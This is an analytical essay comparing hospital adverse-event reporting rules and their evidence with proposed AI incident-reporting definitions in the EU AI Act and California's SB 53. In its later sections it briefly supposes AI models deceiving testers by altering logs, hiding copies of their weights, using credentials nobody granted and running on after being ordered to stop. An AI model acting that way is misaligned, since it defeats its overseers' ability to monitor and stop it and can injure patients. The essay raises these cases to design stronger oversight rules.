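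Medicare also has an event list. In October 2008, the month of the study, it stopped paying hospitals extra to treat ten categories of condition that patients acquire in hospital, such as certain catheter infections. The physicians found nine of these.

| Definition | Events covered, out of 302 | Deaths covered, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| National Quality Forum list | 5 | 2 |
| Medicare list of hospital-acquired conditions | 9 | 0 |
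| Joint Commission threshold (estimate) | About 45 | 12 |

The estimate assumes that an event that contributed to a death also "results in" death under the commission's definition. Even if some of the 12 deaths did not qualify, the threshold would cover several times as many events as either list. But it would probably exclude the three bedsores on the forum's list, because hospitals treated them in time and they caused only temporary harm.

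The study covers one month and mostly older patients, and the inspectors acknowledged that they had probably missed some events. The list's exact share is also uncertain because the sample included only five listed events. Medicare's two lists still had low coverage ten years later, when the HHS Office of Inspector General repeated the study with patients from October 2018. One list covered 5% of the harm events and the other 2%.

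A severity threshold misses different cases, because the same failure can cause harm above or below it. The physicians found 17 cases in which medication caused dangerously low blood sugar, of which six were adverse events and 11 did only temporary harm. They thought many of the temporary events could have become serious if staff had not intervened in time. In some, the harm was temporary only because another illness had kept the patient in hospital long enough for staff to treat the low blood sugar. A hospital that studied only cases above the threshold would examine the six adverse events and miss most of the others, although the cause may have been the same.

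### How 100 harm events became one report

The inspectors then checked how many of these events hospitals had reported to their states. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) covers 293 events for which hospitals supplied information. The inspectors compared each event with the state's rules and collected any report the hospital had sent.

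In 2008, 25 states and the District of Columbia had reporting systems, and 11 of these 26 systems used the forum's list or a modified version of it. Most required reports of only some harm events, usually those that caused death or permanent disability and those, such as infections, that could affect other patients. The results therefore cover a mixture of lists and thresholds and do not show which design produced better reporting.

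| Stage | Events remaining, out of 100 | Events lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| A Medicare patient suffered harm from hospital care | 100 | |
| The state had a reporting system | 60 | 40 |
| The event met the state's definition | 12 | 48 |
| The hospital reported it | 1 | 11 |

Where a reporting system existed, about 80% of harm events fell outside its definition of a reportable event. Hospitals failed to report 32 of the 35 events (91%) that met the definition. Non-reporting therefore removed a larger share of the events it could affect, but the definitions excluded more than four times as many events.

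Based on the same figures, the states would have received 12 reports for every 100 harm events if every hospital had complied with the existing rules. If the states with systems had instead required reports of all harm, and hospitals had kept reporting at the same rate, they would have received about five. These numbers are rough because the sample contained so few reports, but they suggest that a wider definition achieves little unless hospitals also get better at reporting.

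Pennsylvania had already tried the wider definition, requiring hospitals to report every harm event, however minor. Of the 35 reportable events, 21 happened there, and hospitals reported three of them: a fall, an allergic reaction and a bedsore, all of which caused temporary harm. Hospitals in the other states reported none of their 14 reportable events. By a rough calculation, the definitions in those states covered only about 9% of the harm events there.

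The definitions worked much better for deaths. Six of the deaths in the sample met a state's definition, even though about 40% of all harm events happened in states with no reporting system. The state rules together covered at least four deaths that were outside the forum's national list as the physicians had applied it, but hospitals did not report any of the six.

Most of these events probably went unreported because staff did not think of them as incidents, not because anyone deliberately concealed them. For 31 of the 32 unreported events, the hospital's own incident system had no record that staff had recognised an event. Administrators told the inspectors that staff often regarded such harm as an expected side effect. The treatment in the patients' records shows that staff had usually noticed that the patient was in trouble, so they apparently saw the bleeding or the failing kidneys.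 The hospital recorded the event internally but did not report it to the state in only one case, that of a Maryland patient who bled excessively.

The Joint Commission also receives few reports, although its threshold is broad. It says the events reported to it are a small portion of the total. Roughly 330 of the 1,575 events in 2024 involved a death, whereas the 2010 study estimated that hospital care had contributed to 15,000 deaths among Medicare patients in one month. The periods differ, and the estimate includes deaths that nobody could have prevented, but neither difference could account for most of the gap. Since reporting is voluntary, the commission's figures mainly show that a broad definition does not produce many reports by itself.

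### Verification against coverage

The main advantage of a list is that someone else can check whether a hospital complied with it. An inspector who suspects wrong-site surgery can compare the consent form with the surgeon's notes and prove that the hospital should have reported it. Under a severity threshold, the inspector needs a clinician to judge how severe the harm was and what caused it. Clinicians can disagree about both, and the inspectors in the 2010 study held weekly calls to keep their physicians' judgements consistent. A threshold therefore makes it easier for a hospital to argue that it didn't have to report an event.

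This advantage belongs mainly to entries without a harm condition. For the 19 entries that have one, the hospital must judge severity much as it would under a threshold, and must also decide whether the event was preventable.

Staff may also fail to notice an event that is easy to check against a list. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) notes that hospital staff had not reported any of the events in the 2010 study that were on the forum's list, even internally. Congress had required that billing codes identify every condition on Medicare's list, but none of the nine conditions that the physicians found could be identified from the bills. In four cases the hospital had entered a code for an infection, but not the code Medicare used to apply its rule. In the other five it had entered no related code. A list makes it easier to prove that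 a report is missing, but someone still has to check for unreported events.

### The case for a threshold in AI

The strongest reason to use a severity threshold for AI is that nobody can list every failure in advance. The forum left its list unchanged from 2011 until the latest edition, while AI developers release new models several times a year. Suppose one AI agent orders drugs for a chain of pharmacies and another manages a wholesaler's stock. The two agents react to each other in a way that neither company foresaw, the pharmacies run out of insulin, and patients die. Someone drafting an event list probably wouldn't have included this failure, but a threshold that covers deaths would apply to it.

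The hospital evidence supports this argument. Medicine has studied for decades how patients come to harm, yet the forum's experts produced a list that covered two of 12 deaths. Because AI lacks settled standards, the forum's preventability criterion would also be hard to apply, and a drafter who applied it strictly might produce a very short list.

However, the threshold did well in the hospital study partly because physicians could read a record that connected the care to the injury. The developer of a general-purpose model usually has no such record for the people its model affects. A threshold is therefore better suited to high-risk systems such as emergency dispatch software, where the organisation using the system can see what happened and tell the provider. Even there, staff may treat a wrong answer as a normal limitation of AI, much as hospital staff treated bleeding as a side effect.

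### The case for a list in AI

A list is more useful for events inside an AI developer, where the evidence is in the company's logs and there may be no injury to measure. Suppose a faulty update switches off the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and engineers notice two days later. A list could make the failure reportable the day they found it, whereas a severity threshold would apply only if someone used the gap to cause serious harm.

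The forum's entry for MRI rooms is a good model for such a rule because it makes a screening failure reportable, and a hospital can apply it without waiting to see whether the magnet injures anyone. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever a safeguard described in the developer's published safety framework stops working on a released model. An auditor could check this by comparing the framework with the logs.

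This kind of entry also partly answers the objection that AI changes too quickly for a list. A model may be able to fail in endless ways, but a developer relies on a limited number of safeguards at any time and can name them. The entry would stay up to date as the developer revised its framework. It would still miss new dangers that the developer had no safeguard against, and a developer could reduce its duty to report by describing fewer safeguards.

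The forum's old test of whether an event is unambiguous helps identify which events suit a list. The theft of model weights passes fairly well, because someone either copied the files without permission or didn't, although the theft may be hard to detect. California's entry on deception does poorly, because a developer could dispute the deception, its purpose or the increase in risk as easily as a hospital disputes the severity of an injury.

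### Combining the two

A drafter can use both designs, as the Joint Commission does with its general definition and named events, but some list entries do not widen what a threshold covers. Of the forum's 28 events, 15 are not on the commission's current list of named events. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum note that 13 of these already meet the commission's general definition. All 13 require serious harm, so naming them may help staff to recognise them but does not add any new kind of event. The other two are the use of the wrong donor's sperm or egg and the unscreened object in the MRI room, which both count whatever the outcome. The document says only that these two "may be considered" under the general definition.

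The EU's rule for high-risk systems already has severity thresholds for death, serious injury and serious damage. Adding named events that require the same harm would do little to extend it, but an entry for failed safeguards would cover events it now misses. California's law, by contrast, has no general threshold for a single death or injury, so its entries on stolen weights and loss of control cover some harm that the rest of the law does not. But if a model causes a single death in some other way, the developer may not have to report it.

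## Wording the definition so that it cannot be argued down

An organisation can admit everything that happened and still avoid a report by disputing one word of the definition. Suppose a patient on a normal dose of a blood thinner bleeds from the stomach and needs a transfusion. The hospital could call the bleed moderate (harm level), blame an old ulcer (causation), say that nobody could have prevented it (preventability), point to the consent form that lists bleeding as a risk (expectedness), or argue that the bleeding began before the patient arrived (setting). It might sincerely believe any of these arguments.

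Researchers have measured how much people agree on several of these elements, usually with raters who had no stake in the answer. The results show how much people can honestly disagree about what a word covers. We can only infer how far an organisation with something to lose would exploit that disagreement, although hospitals' letters to regulators in Pennsylvania give some idea.

### Harm level

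Most of these studies report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two nurses grade the same 100 injuries, each rates 50 as severe, and they agree on 80. Chance alone would produce about 50 matches, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect.

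Correcting for chance agreement matters when nearly every answer is the same. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors reviewing prisoners' records agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply that the doctors would have agreed in about 92% of cases by chance alone.

Two American harm scales have had the most testing. One of them, the NCC MERP index, sorts medication errors into nine categories, from circumstances that could cause an error to an error that contributes to a death. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of a drug-error database sorted 27 scenarios, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61. Some had a paper or computer algorithm to guide them, but it made no difference. When the researchers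 merged the nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74.

The other scale, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), covers every kind of patient safety event. For *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015), Williams, Szekendi and colleagues sent nine scenarios to hospital quality and safety managers in 2011, and again in 2012 after the agency revised the scale. Agreement (kappa) was 0.51 with the original version and 0.47 with the revision, or 0.58 among the more experienced raters. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of managers chose the same score. With the revised scale, they had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm. This is a problem for the Joint Commission's threshold, which separates severe harm from moderate harm.

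Nurses agreed less about the severity of harm. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) gave nine similar scenarios to 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals. Nearly all the nurses had received safety training, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.21. For an allergic reaction to contrast dye, 46% chose moderate harm and 40% chose severe harm. If a law required reports of severe harm, this reaction could be reportable or not depending on which nurse filled in the form. The nurses agreed most about wrong-site surgery, which 71% put in the top category, but they may have recognised it as a notorious event instead of grading the injury. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) also found relatively poor agreement among nurses who used AHRQ's definitions.

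People agree more readily about what they can observe. In *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, hospital pharmacists in China graded drug-related problems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 on how severe a problem was, but 0.86 on whether staff had resolved it.

These figures measure agreement across a whole scale, so they don't show how often two people would disagree on the yes-or-no decision of whether to report. But they do suggest that an organisation can often choose the milder of two reasonable grades.

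The EU rule on critical infrastructure applies only if a disruption is both "serious and irreversible", so a provider can avoid it by successfully disputing either word. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that, in the Commission's draft guidance, a disruption is irreversible if nobody can reliably restore the service without long lead times. The permanent loss of a rail junction or a power substation would qualify. This reading is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, since a utility can eventually build another substation. However, the draft sets no minimum lead time. If an AI system destroys a substation and the grid operator reroutes power in three days, the provider can argue that the operator reversed the disruption and that only equipment was lost.

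A limit on duration would be harder to dispute. For example, a law could require a report when more than 50,000 customers lose a service for over 12 hours. The Commission's list of health harms already works partly this way, since hospital admission is a recorded fact even if people disagree about how serious the illness was.

### Causation

A hospital can accept that an injury was severe and still attribute it to the patient's disease. In the English prison study, the doctors and the research team agreed on whether avoidable harm had occurred in 69% of 335 cases, with a kappa of 0.37. Much of the disagreement was about whether poor care had led to an injury, as the doctors often thought there had been harm where the team saw substandard care that had not caused any.

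Pennsylvania has tried to reduce this kind of dispute. Its law defines a serious event as one involving a patient's clinical care that results in death, or that compromises safety and results in an "unanticipated injury" needing additional health care. The Patient Safety Authority, an independent state agency that runs the reporting system, interprets the definition together with the state's Department of Health. Under their *Final Guidance for Acute Healthcare Facility Determinations of Reporting Requirements* (2014), a hospital may have to report an event even if it does not know the cause, such as when a healthy patient dies unexpectedly during elective surgery. Some hospitals objected that nobody can report an undetermined event. The agencies replied that hospitals already reported infections and bedsores without knowing their precise causes.

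The Patient Safety Authority and Department of Health's *Final Guidance for Acute Health Care Facility Determinations of Reporting Requirements* (2017), which covers bedsores, points out that the law requires an event to "involve the clinical care of a patient" but does not require that the hospital's care caused it. The guidance still excludes deaths and injuries that come from the patient's disease alone.

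The EU's definition still leaves room for argument, although its phrase "directly or indirectly" seems to settle the question in the same way. The Commission's proposed test depends on whether the harm would have happened without the fault, which nobody can observe. Suppose dispatch software ranks a stroke call too low and the patient spends an extra month in hospital. The provider could argue that every ambulance was busy that evening, so a correct ranking would not have brought one any sooner.

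Article 73 limits this defence, because a provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely. A drafter could limit it further by replacing "lead to" with Pennsylvania's "involve". That word alone would cover too much, since a dispatch system that ranks every emergency call is involved in every death that follows a call. A better rule might require a report whenever a system gives a wrong output, someone relies on it and the person affected then suffers a listed harm. The authority could later consider whether the error caused the harm.

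### Preventability

The National Quality Forum lists an event only if it is largely preventable. Clinicians agree about preventability roughly as well as they do about harm. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* compared three sets of criteria that clinicians used to judge whether harm from medication had been preventable. Kappa between clinicians was 0.53 to 0.55 for all three sets, but fell to between 0.30 and 0.40 when they had to separate definitely preventable events from probably preventable ones. The three sets gave almost identical results, with kappas of at least 0.88 between them, so the choice of clinician mattered much more than the choice of criteria.

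*What is preventable harm in healthcare*, a review of definitions, found kappas for agreement between reviewers from 0.23 to 0.95. Kappa averaged 0.82 in studies that asked whether a reasonable change to a process would prevent a recurrence, but 0.54 in those that asked whether staff had followed guidelines. The studies examined different kinds of harm, so the wording may not explain the gap. If it does, the forum has chosen the approach that produces less agreement, because its criterion refers to accepted standards of care.

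England's health service keeps a list of "never events", which it defines as wholly preventable because strong national safeguards against them exist. In 2021 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, then England's national safety investigator, found that some of the listed events had no such safeguards. Under the definition, those events should come off the list, even though hospitals particularly need to learn about events that lack strong safeguards. A preventability test can therefore exclude some of the most useful reports.

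Opinions about what is preventable also change. The Patient Safety Authority and Department of Health noted that infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, had once seemed an unavoidable part of care. Rates have since fallen about tenfold, and most people would now call them preventable infections.

Partly for this reason, Pennsylvania leaves error and preventability out of its definition. Seven letters opposed this, and one warned that hospitals would report less if they feared that reporting blameless events would lead to lawsuits. The agencies argued instead that if the definition required an error, people could treat each report as an admission of negligence.

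None of the AI definitions requires an incident to be preventable, and the hospital evidence supports leaving that condition out. If a law included it, a developer whose model helped someone build a weapon could argue that the incident was not preventable, because no known method stops every attempt to bypass a model's safeguards. The argument might well be correct, but the authority would still need to know about the incident.

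### Expectedness

Pennsylvania's definition does depend on what was expected, because it includes the word "unanticipated". Surgeons know that some of their patients will bleed or develop an infection, so a hospital can argue that it anticipated any familiar complication. The agencies had to decide whose expectations counted, and they chose those of a "reasonably prudent patient", who rarely expects an uncommon complication.

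They drew two rules from this. Listing a complication on a consent form does not make it anticipated, and a hospital must report a serious event even if its complication rate is within normal benchmarks. Hospitals objected to both rules. They argued in eleven comments that a complication the patient had consented to should not count, and in seven that the agencies should delete the rule on benchmarks. One comment included a proposal to exempt any known complication that staff had recognised and treated in time, if the patient had consented to the risk. That exemption would have excluded a large share of surgical harm.

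The agencies agreed that incontinence after removal of the prostate, which affects half of patients, is anticipated, and that death from a reaction to anaesthesia, which occurs in one in 100,000 operations, is not. They could not agree on a frequency threshold between the two, so they left hospitals with "broad discretion" to set their own.

The guidance took effect in April 2015. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New standards double Pennsylvania patient-harm reporting*, reports of serious events rose 9% over that year, while the monthly average for incidents, Pennsylvania's category for events without such an injury, fell slightly. This pattern fits hospitals moving events into the more serious category, but they were also training their staff at the time, so the new wording may not explain the whole change.

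Hospitals continued to file some serious events as incidents. The Patient Safety Authority's *"CORRECT" Classification and Reporting of a Patient Safety Event* (2023) describes a review of patients who had to return to surgery. Hospitals had filed many of these cases as incidents, although most should have been filed as serious events. Pennsylvania collects reports in both categories (326,672 in 2025, according to the Patient Safety Authority, 2026), so the state still received these cases. A state that collects only serious events would have missed them. The agency did not accuse hospitals of misclassifying cases deliberately, and it attributed inconsistent reporting partly to the complexity of healthcare.

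It responded by reminding hospitals of a test in the 2014 guidance. A hospital may treat a complication as anticipated only if it told that particular patient that the probability was high and recorded this in the chart or on the consent form. The standard consent discussion does not meet this test. If the hospital skipped either step, the complication is a serious event.

In April 2026, when hospitals had been reporting under the law for almost 22 years, the agencies issued another update, with a new definition of injury and a clarification of "unanticipated events". Highmark's *Issues for the week ending May 1, 2026* (2026) reports that the agencies chose these topics partly because of inconsistencies in the data.

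The Commission's draft guidance on the EU AI Act introduces something similar to "unanticipated", although the Act itself does not use that word. Whether a system has malfunctioned depends partly on its technical documentation, which the provider writes. If the documentation for the dispatch software gives an error rate of 3% for strokes, the provider can argue that a missed stroke was one of the expected 3% and that the system worked as specified. Hospitals made the same argument about benchmarks. The final guidance could adopt Pennsylvania's answer, that an event within the expected rate is still reportable.

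California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and its second kind of critical safety incident is harm from such a risk. A developer could therefore argue that a disaster was not reportable because nobody could have foreseen it. A court might reject this argument, but the wording leaves room for it, and other developers have the most to learn from the most surprising disasters. SB 53 needs the word "foreseeable" to limit which risks a developer must assess in advance, but the word serves no useful purpose in a reporting duty, which applies after the harm has happened.

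### Setting and origin

A hospital can also accept that an injury occurred but argue that it began elsewhere. For bedsores, which clinicians call pressure ulcers or pressure injuries, staff record whether the patient had the sore on arrival and grade most sores from stage 1 to stage 4 by the depth of the damage. A hospital can avoid having a sore counted against it by coding it as present on admission, or make a deep sore look less serious by giving it a lower stage. Payment rules that penalise hospital-acquired sores add a motive for both.

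Pennsylvania's reporting form required the time when the patient acquired the sore but not its stage, as Feil (2015) noted. In 2017 the Patient Safety Authority and Department of Health declined to use the stage to decide whether a sore is a serious event. They had received two comments against counting stage 2 sores, both in favor of limiting the category to wounds that go through the full thickness of the skin and need more than a dressing. The agencies answered that staging measures only tissue loss. They ask instead whether the sore needs care that only a licensed professional can provide.

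The agencies compromised on sores already present on admission, which are reportable only if they worsen in hospital. Some hospitals had protested that such sores did not arise from their care. The agencies replied that the duty to report depends on the injury to the patient, not on whether the hospital was at fault.

The exception for deep tissue injuries leaves room for dispute. In these injuries, the damage lies beneath intact skin and may open into a severe wound days later even with the best treatment. If the injury was present on admission, the hospital need not report the wound when it first appears. A hospital that finds an open sore on the third day could therefore argue that the damage was already there, unseen, when the patient arrived. Neither set of guidance includes data on how often hospitals do this. A dated skin examination on the day of admission would help to settle many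 cases, because staff would record the skin's condition before they knew whether the record would affect a reporting decision.

California's fourth category has a similar exception. Deception by a frontier model does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit" that behaviour. Developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a test without having to report each success. But if a model hides a failed step during a routine coding test and then alters the log that would have revealed it, the developer can argue that it designs all its tests to elicit misbehaviour, including deception. On that reading, almost nothing that happens before release would be reportable, and only the developer knows what the test was for.

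A dated test plan could serve the same purpose as the skin examination. The exception would apply only if the developer had named deception in the plan before the test. It should also end when the effects leave the test environment, for example if the model reaches a real company's servers. A drafter could also borrow the rule on worsening sores, so that a developer could not dismiss deception in ordinary use as something it had already seen in testing.

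The EU's exclusion is harder to fix with a test plan because the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, whatever its purpose.

### Increased risk, lost control and stolen weights

Some terms in the American laws have no close hospital equivalent, such as California's requirement that deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" to be reportable. Hospital raters often reached only moderate agreement, even with a written scale and an injury that had already happened. A developer has no agreed scale for catastrophic risk and must judge a harm that has not occurred. If its monitoring system caught the deception, the developer can also argue that its safeguards worked and the risk never rose, which gives developers that are better at catching deception a stronger case for not reporting it.

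A firmer rule would name the reportable acts and leave out the estimate of risk. It might cover a model that disables or alters a log, falsifies the result of a safety test, or hides a copy of its weights. The developer could still dispute whether the model acted deceptively, so the rule should describe what the model did, not why.

"Loss of control" is vaguer still, because SB 53 does not define it. An AI agent might obtain administrator passwords nobody gave it, shut down a hospital's computers and injure a patient before engineers stop it 40 minutes later. The developer could argue that it never lost control, because its engineers shut the agent down. A drafter could replace the phrase with facts that appear in logs, such as an agent continuing to run after an authorised person orders it to stop, or using credentials nobody granted it.

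Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report any fire alarm or sprinkler system that is out of service for four hours or more in a 24-hour period. Nobody has to show that a fire was likely. An AI law could similarly require a report when a safeguard, such as a monitoring tool or a filter on dangerous requests, is out of service for a set number of hours.

The theft of model weights is a clear event, but SB 53 makes it reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer can truthfully say that it knows of no injury, and it has little reason to look for one. If investigators connect the stolen model to a death, the developer can argue that the thieves could have carried out the same attack with a freely available model, so the theft did not cause the death. Removing the injury condition would remove both arguments.

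Illinois may require developers to report unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody is injured. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), which summarises the state's SB 315, lists such access without mentioning injury, but mentions death or injury for loss of control. The summary may omit a condition, so a developer would need to check the statute.

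### A ranking, and the cost of bright lines

The table ranks the five elements from most to least resistant to gaming. The order is a judgement, because no study has compared all five or tested them on organisations that stood to lose from a report.

| Element | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and origin | No kappa. Hospitals in Pennsylvania contested responsibility for sores that patients arrived with. | Strong if a dated record made before the event settles the question, weak if the answer depends on someone's purpose. |
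| Harm level | Kappa of 0.21 among nurses (Lee and colleagues), about 0.5 among managers (Williams and colleagues) and 0.61 for medication errors. | Death, hospital admission and hours of lost service are firmer than "serious" or "severe". |
| Causation | Kappa of 0.37 between doctors and researchers in the English prison study, for avoidable harm as a whole. | Weaker in AI, where often no single record connects a model to an injury. |
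| Preventability | Kappa of 0.53 to 0.55 for harm from medication, and 0.23 to 0.95 across the studies in the review. | Weaker when the rater has a stake, because calling an event preventable comes close to admitting fault. |
| Expectedness | No kappa. Pennsylvania found many returns to surgery in the wrong category. | Weakest, because the organisation that must report often writes the document that sets the expectation. |

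Preventability should rank below causation, even though the kappa figures alone would put it above. A severity threshold needs some link between the event and the harm, but a drafter can leave out preventability, as Pennsylvania did. The same is true of expectedness.

Most of the firmer wordings suggested for AI replace a judgement with a fact or number that anyone can check. The drawback is that they also cover events that don't matter. In Pennsylvania, a nurse who catches a fainting patient and lowers them to the floor must report a fall. The Patient Safety Authority and Department of Health also require a report of any fire, even one that staff put out in seconds. Similarly, an AI rule that covered every altered log would produce reports about coding agents that had only tidied up old files.

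An organisation can also follow the wording of a bright-line rule without serving its purpose. A hospital whose sprinklers fail for three and a half hours every day never reaches Pennsylvania's limit. If an update stopped a filter from blocking anything but the filter stayed switched on, its developer could truthfully record no downtime. The EU's proposed test for property damage is a repair cost above 5% of the purchase price, which gives a provider a reason to prefer the lower of two estimates.

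Pennsylvania's 2014 guidance prevents one such evasion. A serious event normally involves an injury that needs additional care, so a hospital might have argued that an injury it never treated did not count. The guidance makes the injury reportable even if staff failed to provide the care or the patient refused it. An AI law could similarly define "out of service" by what the filter blocks in a regular test, rather than whether it is switched on. Each such fix makes the rule longer and works only against evasions that someone has thought of. A general clause for events that defeat the rule's purpose would cover more cases, but organisations could then argue about what the purpose was.

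## Deciding who classifies an event, when the clock starts and what a report sets off

An organisation has little reason to dispute a definition unless meeting it has consequences. In Pennsylvania, a hospital must tell the patient in writing within seven days if it files an injury as a serious event, but not if it files the same injury as an incident. The hospital's choice can therefore decide whether the patient learns of a possible mistake, and perhaps whether they sue.

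Suppose reporting an incident would cost an AI developer $500,000 in legal work and lost business, and the fine for failing to report is $1 million. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out, the expected fine is $100,000, so it can expect to save money by not reporting. A regulator can change this by raising the fine, making discovery more likely or making reports cheaper. Few companies would make this calculation openly, but the same pressures can sway an honest person who is unsure about a borderline case.

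### Medicare's refusal to pay

When Medicare stopped paying extra for certain hospital-acquired conditions in October 2008, it relied on hospitals to identify them. A hospital marks on each bill whether a diagnosis was present when the patient arrived. An infection usually counts as present on arrival if staff detected it within 48 hours of admission. Medicare may pay more for treating an infection that was present on arrival, but the hospital bears the cost of treating one that was not.

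The policy probably did not reduce infections. Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, used infection counts from 398 hospitals and health systems in a national surveillance network, which are separate from bills. They followed two infections that the policy targeted, bloodstream infections from central lines and urinary infections from bladder catheters, and, for comparison, a type of pneumonia that it did not target. Rates were already falling before the policy, and none of the three changed significantly after it. After adjusting for the earlier trend, the ratio of the rate after the policy to the rate before it was 1.00 for bloodstream infections and 1.03 for urinary infections.

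Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, found a more favourable result in data from 1,381 hospitals, about half of which supplied infection counts. The policy was associated with an 11% reduction in the rate of change of bloodstream infections and a 10% reduction for urinary infections. It made no measurable difference to deep bedsores, which trained nurses counted on a set day each quarter, or to falls that caused injury. Waters and colleagues suggest that penalties worked only where hospitals already had proven ways to prevent harm.

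However, their infection data began just nine months before the policy, which is too short to establish a trend. The other study had 33 months of data from before the policy and compared the results with an infection the policy didn't target, which makes its finding of no effect more convincing. But its sample was smaller and drew heavily on the Northeast. Hospitals had another reason to improve, because in 2006 a project in Michigan had published reductions of up to 66% in bloodstream infections across more than 100 intensive care units.

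There is better evidence that some hospitals billed their own infections as present on admission. Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, analysed nearly a million Medicare hospital stays from 2009 and 2010. They could not see when each infection had really begun, so they compared states. Some states already required hospitals to report adverse events to a state agency, under rules that had nothing to do with Medicare payment. Bastani and colleagues looked for three requirements in those rules:

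- a number that identifies the patient's medical record or bill;
- a detailed description of the event;
- the cause of the event.

They classed eight states with at least two of these as strongly regulated, including Minnesota, New York and Florida. California and Pennsylvania were in the weaker group, along with the states with no reporting system.

Hospitals in the eight states billed for more infections acquired in hospital, and fewer that were present on admission, than hospitals in other states. They should have shown the opposite pattern, because they did better on most measures of care and were probably quicker to detect infections. Sicker patients in the other states could not explain the difference, because they would have had more infections of both kinds.

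Bastani and colleagues estimate that hospitals in the weaker group wrongly billed about 10,800 infections a year as present on admission, or 18.5% of the catheter infections they billed that way. The estimate assumes that patients in the two groups of states were equally prone to infection after statistical adjustment. It also assumes that hospitals in the eight states never miscoded an infection, so the true number could be higher. The researchers could not determine whether hospitals miscoded infections deliberately or by mistake.

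A state reporting system alone made no significant difference to hospitals' Medicare bills. Requiring hospitals to identify the patient had a clearer effect than requiring them to describe the event, perhaps because an official can use a record number to find the chart. A hospital that had given the state this number would also have taken a risk if it told Medicare that the same patient arrived with the infection.

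Direct checks of medical records have produced different results on how accurately hospitals code infections. Meddings and colleagues (2010, discussed by Bastani and colleagues) compared bills with 80 medical records at the University of Michigan. Coders rarely billed for urinary catheter infections, and often marked infections as present on admission when the record indicated that the patient caught them in hospital. The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed a few hundred records from across the country and found very little miscoding. Hospital infections are rare enough that results can easily differ between samples of this size.

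For bedsores, the evidence of miscoding is weaker. In *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation*, Averill, Hughes and colleagues (2016) used Medicare bills to count stage 3 and stage 4 sores, the two stages that affect payment. Hospitals billed 21,993 as hospital-acquired in 2010 and 22,513 in 2014, or 0.15% of patients in both years. Averill and colleagues argue that this number would have fallen if hospitals had been hiding severe sores. They see no reason to think hospitals miscoded sores to any substantial degree, and point out that false bills carry legal risks.

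Their argument suggests that miscoding did not grow between 2010 and 2014, but the policy began in 2008. Hospitals could have changed their coding before the first year of the data and then kept miscoding at a steady rate. Two other counts in the same bills did rise, by 14% for severe sores marked as present on admission and by 58% for hospital-acquired sores with a lower stage or no stage recorded. Hospitals could have produced those increases by moving severe sores into safer categories, or by examining patients' skin and recording its condition more carefully.

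Federal reviews of patient charts found a 23.5% fall in hospital-acquired sores of all stages over the same four years, but the severe sores recorded in Medicare bills did not decline at all. If hospitals had increasingly hidden sores from Medicare, the bills should have shown a larger fall than the charts. Averill and colleagues think the reported improvement is unreliable.

Medicare wanted hospitals to examine patients more closely, and its officials predicted that nonpayment would lead them to inspect patients' skin on admission and give better care. Wald, Richard and colleagues (2012) interviewed representatives of 14 hospitals for *Chief nursing officers’ perspectives on Medicare’s hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy*. Their study supports the view that the policy drew attention to checking for sores and documenting them, though all 14 hospitals belonged to a programme for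 improving the care of older patients and may have been keener than most. Hospital staff also told Bastani and colleagues that strict state rules had led hospitals to build additional systems for detecting and preventing infections. A penalty can therefore bring attention and money to safety even if it also makes the resulting numbers less trustworthy.

Larger penalties have not clearly worked better. Since October 2014, Medicare has also cut payments by 1% to the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for hospital-acquired conditions. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared operations the programme targeted with operations it did not. It found no significant effect on infections after abdominal hysterectomy or colon surgery, although the data covered only the programme's first year. Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues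 (2021) write in *Measurement matters* that early evaluations reported fewer harms, but later studies found no clear link between the penalty and a hospital's quality of care. They suspect that frequent changes to the scoring method are partly responsible.

This design gives hospitals another reason to classify events downward. A quarter of hospitals must always pay, so a hospital that codes its infections accurately can fall into the worst quarter if others code theirs inaccurately.

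### Public reports, fines and letters to patients

Each year Minnesota publishes the number of listed events that each named hospital reported. A patient who knows of a retained sponge can check whether the hospital's total includes one, which would be impossible with an anonymous summary. But readers may take a high number as a sign of poor care when it reflects honest reporting. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) similarly argued that hospitals with higher infection rates in Medicare's published data may be the more truthful ones.

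Minnesota was among the eight states where miscoding appeared less common, so publicity and accurate coding can coexist. But this doesn't show that publicity made the coding accurate, because Bastani and colleagues grouped states by the information each state required, and Medicare was publishing infection rates for hospitals nationwide.

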